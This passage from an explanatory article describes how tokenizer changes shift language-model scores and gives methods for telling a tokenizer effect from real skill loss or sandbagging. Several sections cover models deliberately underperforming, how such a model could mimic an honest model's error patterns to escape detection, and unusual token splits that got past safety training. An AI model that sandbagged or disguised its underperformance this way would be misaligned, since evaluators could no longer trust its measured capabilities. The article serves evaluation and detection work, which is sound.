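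Smaller models benefited much less. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning did worse than the ordinary instruction-following version on most tasks. On maps from the puzzle game Sokoban, it scored 11%, compared with 29% for the ordinary version. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning version scored 69% on the same maps, compared with 37% for the ordinary version of that size, but it still failed almost completely on ciphers and character grids.

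Hou and colleagues also forced the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to use a fixed number of reasoning tokens on the biological sequences. Accuracy rose up to about 2,048 tokens and then fell. To reach the longer budgets, they inserted the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped, which may have caused some of the later errors by leading it to change correct answers. More reasoning does not automatically remove the effect in a small model, though the token count at which accuracy starts to fall probably depends on this method.

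Results on long arithmetic follow much the same pattern as those of the larger models in *SubTokenTest*. Kreitner and colleagues tested models from 2025, and nearly all of them could compare and sort numbers almost perfectly. But on multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations, no model without extended reasoning got more than 60% of the significant digits right before its first error. Reasoning models did far better, but often wrote 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

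For some tasks, targeted training is a remedy that takes less compute than changing the tokenizer. *Number Cookbook* describes fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on number problems for only 800 steps, with its three-digit tokens unchanged. The table compares the fine-tuned model with GPT-4o, which groups digits the same way, on adding decimals. Another version of Llama was trained to write out a fixed procedure before answering.

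| Digits | GPT-4o, direct | Fine-tuned Llama, direct | Fine-tuned Llama, written procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| 6 | 66% | 79% | 100% |
| 7 | 49% | 74% | Too long for the 2,000-token limit |

The smaller model beat GPT-4o without a new tokenizer. Writing out the steps removed the remaining errors when the steps fit within the limit, but it was about 17 times slower. Fine-tuning did little to improve some other skills, such as picking out a particular digit of a long number, so a developer can't rely on it to fix every weakness.

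Tools can remove almost all of the tokenizer's effect. If a model passes a sum to a calculator or writes a short program to count letters, its score depends on whether it calls the tool when needed and copies the input correctly. An awkward grouping of digits no longer affects the calculation itself, though Kreitner and colleagues point out that using tools adds delay and new opportunities for mistakes.

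The reasoning models in these tests date from 2025, and later ones probably do at least as well. For models that always reason, such as Claude Fable 5.2, a tokenizer effect may appear more as longer, more expensive answers than as wrong ones. A benchmark that records only accuracy would not show this.

### What "purely representational" should mean

People sometimes describe a drop in scores after a tokenizer switch as purely representational, meaning that the model kept the ability and failed only because of how the text was split. Strictly, this claim requires that the model solve the same problems when the text is split differently, with unchanged weights and no extra forward passes. Otherwise, the additional training or computation could explain the improvement.

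Hugging Face's test on Llama 3 8B fits this definition best, because it reversed the direction of digit grouping without changing the weights, the text or the token count of each number. The effect was modest, and the reversal helped only at some lengths.

Singh and Strouse's comma test on GPT-3.5 comes close, and they found a much larger effect, even against a control with the same number of tokens. However, the two versions differ as text, and numbers written like 8,302,080 were presumably far more common in GPT-3.5's training data than numbers written like 830,208,0. Their tests with other separators reduce this problem but don't remove it. The gap returned in GPT-4 Turbo, but that evidence has the same limitation. Only the part of GPT-4 Turbo's decline that disappears with commas would count as representational.

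Most of the large figures, including the 18.4 points on CUTE and the 49.4 points in multiplication, do not meet the definition because they come from comparing separately trained models with different weights. They are good evidence that the choice of tokenizer affected the outcome of training, but the weaker model may never have learned the skill.

This distinction matters because of Baeumel and colleagues' argument about output tokens. If three-digit tokens made the training task harder, the model may have learned it less well, and splitting the numbers differently afterwards would probably not help.

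The gains from reasoning in o4-mini do not meet the definition either. The weights and the tokenizer stayed the same, but the model had many more forward passes. These gains show that the model could do the tasks with enough steps, but not whether token boundaries had stopped it before. The scores for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 and for GPT-4 and GPT-5 fit the definition even less, because the weights, the training and the tokenizer all changed within each pair.

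## How can an evaluator tell a tokenizer effect from a real or deliberate drop?

An evaluator can often detect a tokenizer effect by changing how the text splits into tokens and checking whether the score recovers. It is harder to rule out a tokenizer effect, or to tell whether a model has lost a skill or is withholding it. Anyone who can send prompts can add separators or study the errors, but feeding a model different tokens for the same text requires access to its weights.

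The table lists the main tests by the access they need, with the result that each explanation predicts.

| Test | Access | Tokenizer effect | Real loss | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separators between digits or letters | Text | Recovers if the separators fix the grouping | Stays low | Stays low, or recovers in any unusual format |
| Pattern of errors | Text | Follows token boundaries or a three-digit cycle | Usually worsens steadily with length | Could take any form |
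| Same task on letters and on words | Text | Only the letter task drops | Either or both drop | Drops wherever the model holds back |
| Same text as different tokens | Weights | Recovers with a better split | Stays low or falls | Stays low, unless the odd tokens disguise the test |
| Fine-tuning on the task | Weights | Rises | Rises with enough examples | Rises, sometimes after one example |

The tokenizer column applies only if the model has the skill and struggles only with the token boundaries. If the new tokenizer instead made the skill harder to learn, the score may never recover, so a lasting drop could still be a tokenizer effect.

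### Check what changed

Before testing a model, an evaluator should check whether the relevant tokens changed. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, did this for two Claude models using Anthropic's token counter. As the number in a short sentence grew from 1 to 40 digits, the token count rose at the 1st, 4th, 7th and every third digit after that, which is consistent with digits being grouped in threes.

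Desyatirikov concludes that the groups start from the left, but token counts alone can't show the direction. Anthropic also describes the counts as estimates.

Token counts for digits matched between Haiku 4.5, from before the 2026 tokenizer change, and Fable 5.1, from after it, so Anthropic seems to have kept groups of three. If a newer Claude model adds worse than an older one, an evaluator therefore has little reason to blame digit grouping, unless the direction of grouping changed.

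If the tokenizer is public, an evaluator can measure the change directly. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tokenizer measurements, includes a score for how well a tokenizer's digit boundaries match right-to-left groups of three. The score, F1, combines the share of the tokenizer's boundaries that are in the right place with the share of the right places that have a boundary. For 12345, it works out as follows:

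| Split | F1 |
|---|---|
| 12, 345 | 1.0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.4 |
| 123, 45 | 0.0 |

Single-digit tokenization scores only 0.4 on this measure, although it did best in most of the controlled arithmetic experiments. The measure is useful for detecting a tokenizer change but not for predicting which model will be better at addition.

A second measure is the entropy of the splitting patterns among numbers of the same length. It is zero for any tokenizer that splits digits by a fixed rule. GPT-2's tokenizer splits 2249, 2250 and 2251 each in a different place, so the entropy for those three numbers is 1.58 bits.

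### Add separators

The simplest test of the model itself is to put commas in the numbers, or spaces between the letters, and see whether the score recovers. The evaluator should give both versions to the old and the new model, because separators can help or hurt any model. If *D* is the old model's lead over the new one, the part of the drop that the separators remove is

$$D_{\text{plain}} - D_{\text{separated}}$$

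Singh and Strouse's comma test on GPT-3.5 is the clearest success of this method. Their control, which places separators at the old left-to-right boundaries, is worth copying because it also helps distinguish a tokenizer effect from sandbagging. A model that holds back only when it recognises a familiar kind of test might do better in any strange format, whereas a tokenizer effect should shrink only when the separators improve the grouping.

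Results for letters are mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that spaces or commas between letters improved counting by 13% to 40% over ordinary BPE tokens. In *StringLLM*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested spaces on a much broader set of 1,511 string tasks, such as reversing a string or finding a piece of text inside it. Across three models and three ways of prompting, the change in average accuracy ranged from −0.4 to +2.1 points.

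These gains are too small to explain much of the failure, although the *StringLLM* paper treats them as evidence that tokens hide the characters. With plain instructions, Llama 3.1 8B solved 12.9% of the tasks without the spaces and 13.1% with them. Separators seem to work best when a task only requires comparing each letter with a target, as in counting.

Adding separators also changes more than the tokens. Spaces count as characters, so adding them can change the correct answer to "take the first 29 characters" unless the prompt says to ignore them. The new format may also be more or less common in the model's training data, and it may affect whether the model cooperates. An evaluator can reduce these problems by trying several separators and checking that the results agree.

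### Look for patterns in the errors

Wrong answers can be more informative than the score. GPT-3.5's errors clustered on the fourth digit, just after a token boundary. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in newer models. They gave each model 100 addition problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer.

GPT-5 was significantly more accurate on numbers whose digit count was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits these numbers into three-digit tokens, with no shorter token at the end.

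Most of the errors were of two types. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For 555555 + 123456, an answer beginning with 567900 matches 5555550 + 123456. The most common shift was the length of a full token, which is three digits for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one digit for the Gemini and Gemma models.

The rate of misalignment errors also rose and fell in a three-digit cycle for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not for Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which tokenize each digit separately.

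The other type is a close carry error, in which the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. These errors looked largely like independent accidents. If a model makes one with probability *p* at each of *n* such columns, its chance of a correct answer is

$$(1-p)^n$$

About a fifth of columns are close carries. If a model has a 2% chance of error at each one (*p* = 2%), it would get about 92% of 20-digit sums and 67% of 100-digit sums right. A general weakness in addition might produce this steady decline with length, whereas a three-digit cycle in accuracy points to the tokens.

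But the cycle doesn't show that the tokenizer lowered the overall score. Bie and colleagues note that models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors in total, so longer tokens may reduce them. An evaluator needs to check whether the cycle is new and whether it contains enough errors to account for the drop.

Each arithmetic operation also needs its own baseline for errors. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small models on 16,991 multiplication problems and found that the errors did not follow the pattern known from addition. When small Qwen models got a digit near the end of the answer wrong, the digit was usually still odd or even as it should have been. An evaluator who expected carry errors could wrongly find this suspicious.

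The signs of sandbagging are harder to predict. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) prompted three small models to underperform on questions with ten answer options. A model that can identify the correct answers and avoids them should score below the 10% expected from guessing, but none did in any subject. Llama 3 8B instead mostly answered E or F, whatever the question. In physics, its accuracy rose by 33 points on questions whose correct answer was E.

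The instruction had little effect on the other two models. When Cacioli told them to pick the least likely answer instead, their accuracy fell as low as 2.4%, so they could avoid correct answers if the instruction was specific enough.

Errors that depend on an option's position would be hard to explain by a tokenizer change. But this pattern came from small models openly told to underperform on multiple-choice questions, so we can infer little from it about how a capable model would fake bad arithmetic. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) points out that a sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the response pattern of an honest one. If it imitated a weaker model with the same tokenizer, its errors could also include the three-digit cycle.

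### Compare letters with words

For string tasks, an evaluator can pair letter tasks with word tasks, as CUTE does, and give both to the old and the new model. If only the letter scores drop, the problem is somewhere in how the new model handles letters.

Evaluators can help distinguish a tokenizer effect from a real or deliberate drop by testing the model on short random strings, whose letters are mostly visible to it. If the model can reverse "qxvkt" but not "table", hidden letters are the likely cause. If it fails on both, hidden letters are a less likely cause.

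The strings should contain only letters. In *StringLLM*, random strings included punctuation and other special characters, and eight of ten models did worse on them than on the paper's other two kinds of text. Llama 3.1 8B did worse on them than on hexadecimal codes, even though its tokenizer split the random strings into smaller pieces.

This comparison can't rule out a deliberate drop, since a model could hold back only on letter tasks. Varying the subject of the text may help. Suppose a model can unscramble words from a recipe but not words from a text about computer security. If the two sets of words have similar lengths and token counts, the tokenizer is an unlikely cause. The developer may have restricted computer security as a subject, or the model may be holding back on it.

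### Feed the same text as different tokens

An evaluator with access to the weights can keep the text the same and change only how it is split into tokens. This avoids the main weakness of separators, which is that they add extra characters to the model's input.

In Hugging Face's test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, grouping digits from the right raised average addition accuracy from 0.699 to 0.791 without retraining. Accuracy on subtraction, multiplication and division did not change significantly. After a few worked examples with right-to-left groups, the model also grouped the digits in its answers from the right.

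When the numbers' length is a multiple of three and the answer has no extra digit, both rules produce the same tokens, so these cases serve as a control. Their results were identical. A difference would have revealed a mistake in the test.

The same model failed when its input was split into single digits, with accuracy falling quickly after the first few digits. Single digits were a much larger departure from the model's training, so this result doesn't show that they are worse for arithmetic.

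In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more tasks on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They regrouped digits from the right for arithmetic and split the text into single characters for the other tasks.

| Task | Usual tokens | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |
| Count a letter | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Find words that spell out an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
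| Choose the description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| CUTE | 68.0% | 52.7% |

Zheng and colleagues' gain in arithmetic is much larger than Hugging Face's nine points. This may be partly because they used ten-digit numbers, which leave a single digit at the end when grouped from the left, while Hugging Face averaged over all lengths, including those where regrouping changed nothing or slightly lowered scores. The two tests don't fully agree, though, because Zheng and colleagues included subtraction, where Hugging Face found no clear effect.

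Evaluators need to be careful when they test with single characters, because this can raise scores on one task and lower them on another. Splitting text this way makes the letters visible, but it also puts the text into a form that was rare in the model's training data. The benefit outweighed the harm in letter counting, but on CUTE all three models that Zheng and colleagues tested did worse with single characters. In *StringLLM*, average scores also fell in seven of nine comparisons.

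To estimate the cost of unfamiliar tokens, an evaluator can apply the same change to tasks that don't depend on spelling. Over 20 benchmarks, Zheng and colleagues measured how much of its usual score each model kept:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

If the score on a letter task holds steady while scores on ordinary tasks fall by a fifth, the visible letters may well have helped. If all the scores fall by a similar amount, the evaluator can learn little from the test about the original drop.

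These models had all been trained to follow instructions. Base models, which lack that training, produced badly misspelled nonsense when their input was split into single characters, so the test is unsuitable for them. Zheng and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word that was split unusually, then asked which one contained a spelling mistake. It did little better than guessing. An unusual split therefore seems to affect a model much as typos do, and may lower a score for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested.

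Random token splits can also lower scores more outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested such splits in 27 languages. On average, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.7% of its score, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. Scores fell more in languages whose words already took many tokens, so an evaluator can't apply a correction measured on English to other languages.

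A score that recovers under different tokens doesn't rule out sandbagging either. Ghosh and Jyothi cite work in which unusual splits of English text got past a model's safety training, so such splits might also weaken a learned habit of underperforming. Here too, the evaluator should test a split that is just as unusual but shouldn't make the task easier, and see whether the score still rises.

### Fine-tuning shows that a skill is within reach

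Further training on a task often raises a low score sharply, but it does so for almost any cause of the low score. *StringLLM* fine-tuned three models on string problems without changing their tokenizers. The scores below are averages over three sets of strings, with the models prompted to write code.

| Model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.9% | 79.6% | 38.8 |
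| Mistral 7B | 26.1% | 82.6% | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 77.5% | 42.9 |

The old tokenizers didn't prevent high scores. But the training examples were Python solutions, so the models may have learned to write better programs for these tasks without learning anything about the letters inside their tokens.

Fine-tuning can also restore an ability that a model was withholding. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black et al. (2025) used models that colleagues had trained to deliberately underperform. Training on one correct example of a task restored full performance in every such model, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been trained to underperform.

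A large gain from one example suggests that the model already had most of the skill, but the evaluator can't tell from it whether the model had been sandbagging, had misunderstood the format or had struggled with the tokens. A gain that takes thousands of examples is even less informative, since the model may have learned the skill from scratch.

### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company releases a new model that scores lower than its predecessor on addition and on reversing words. Outsiders have only text access. Token counts suggest that the old tokenizer splits numbers into single digits and the new one splits them into groups of three. Both models must answer directly.

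The evaluator starts with 1,200 addition problems, 400 at each of three lengths, and repeats all of them with separators.

| Addition test | Old model | New model | Old model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 digits, plain | 372 of 400 | 376 of 400 | −1 point |
| 10 digits, plain | 368 of 400 | 300 of 400 | 17 points |
| 11 digits, plain | 364 of 400 | 284 of 400 | 20 points |
| All lengths, plain | 1,104 of 1,200 | 960 of 1,200 | 12 points |
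| Commas, grouped from the right | 1,098 of 1,200 | 1,104 of 1,200 | −0.5 points |
| Hash signs, grouped from the left | 1,092 of 1,200 | 948 of 1,200 | 12 points |

Commas remove 12 − (−0.5) = 12.5 points of the old model's lead, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Hash signs at the left-to-right boundaries remove none of it. The new model also has no trouble with nine-digit numbers, which split into full groups.

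The evaluator can conclude that the drop in addition scores is a tokenizer effect. A sandbagging model would have to do nine-digit sums normally and improve when commas were added but not when hash signs were. That is possible, but there is no reason to expect it. The evaluator could strengthen this conclusion by also testing hash signs at the right-to-left boundaries, in case commas helped only because they are familiar.

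For the second drop, the evaluator uses 500 items per test. Token counts suggest that both tokenizers split the random strings almost entirely into single letters.

| Reversal test | Old model | New model | Old model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters of a common word | 350 of 500 | 290 of 500 | 12 points |
| Same words, hyphens between letters | 355 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 11 points |
| Letters of a random string | 430 of 500 | 365 of 500 | 13 points |
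| Words of a sentence | 480 of 500 | 485 of 500 | −1 point |

The old model's lead stays about the same however visible the letters are in the tokens, so the current token boundaries don't explain why the new model has become worse at reversing letters. The new model can still follow the instruction, since it can reverse the words of a sentence.

The two drops therefore have different explanations. The evaluator can conclude that the reversal skill was lost or withheld, but can't tell which from text access alone. The new tokenizer might still have contributed by making the skill harder to learn. To test that, the company would have to train a version of the new model with the old tokenizer.

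### Adjust a trend for a new tokenizer

A tokenizer switch can also look like a slowdown to analysts who track progress over several model generations. Suppose four successive models score 60, 70, 68 and 78 on a spelling test, and the developer replaced the tokenizer after the second. A straight line fitted to all four scores shows a gain of 5.2 points per generation, but the gain between models with the same tokenizer was 10 points both before and after the switch.

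One remedy is to fit a separate offset for each tokenizer:

$$S_i = a + b\,x_i + \delta_{k(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *S* is the score of model *i*, *x* is its generation, and *b* is the gain per generation. *δ* is the offset for the model's tokenizer *k*, which is zero for the first tokenizer, and *ε* is noise. In the example, *b* is 10 and the second tokenizer's offset is −12. For scores close to 0% or 100%, log-odds are a better scale than percentages, since a percentage can't keep changing in a straight line near its limits.

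The method needs at least two models with the same tokenizer. If every model had its own, the offsets would fit any set of scores perfectly and leave nothing to estimate the trend from. The offset also includes the effects of everything else the developer changed at the same time, such as the training data, so it does not measure the tokenizer effect alone.

For prediction loss, the analyst should convert every model to bits per byte before fitting anything. No such conversion exists for task scores.

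Small drops may only be noise from the training run. Hugging Face estimates the standard deviation for each task from four seeds, and in its illustration this is about 3.4 points. The difference between two models then has a standard deviation of 3.4 × √2, or 4.8 points, so a drop of less than about 10 points could easily be chance. Companies rarely train a large model several times, so outsiders have to use a noise estimate from smaller ones.

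Most English benchmarks probably need no adjustment for the tokenizer. *Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) compared six tokenizers in models of about 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters, with otherwise the same design and training text. On English multiple-choice questions and summaries, the ranking of the tokenizers in the smaller models did not reliably hold in the larger ones.

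In translation, the tokenizers ranked nearly the same at both model sizes, and the choice of tokenizer had a large effect. A small model with the multilingual Aya 23 tokenizer had an average error score of 8.7, compared with 9.6 for a large model with GPT-2's tokenizer. In this controlled experiment, a poorly suited tokenizer made a larger model perform worse than a smaller one. However, the test involved languages that were largely missing from the training text, and it did not measure arithmetic or spelling.

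It makes sense to flag only the tasks known to be sensitive to tokenization: arithmetic without tools, letter manipulation and translation into languages that the tokenizer splits into many short tokens. An analyst can fit the trend with and without these tasks and report both results. If the results differ, the tokenizer switch may explain part of the apparent change in pace.

An analyst who plots scores against model size should exclude the embedding table from the parameter count. The smaller models that Lotz and colleagues trained range from 337 million to 566 million parameters only because their vocabularies differ in size.

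Published results often lack the information needed for any of these adjustments. In the survey by Baeumel and colleagues, 83 papers compared models with different rules for tokenizing digits without noting the difference, 20 tested only one kind of tokenizer, and 6 could not be classified because the developers had not disclosed enough.

Baeumel and colleagues could not estimate how many of those 83 comparisons would change if the digit rule were taken into account. They recommend listing the rule alongside a model's size and training data and, where possible, comparing models that share the same rule.
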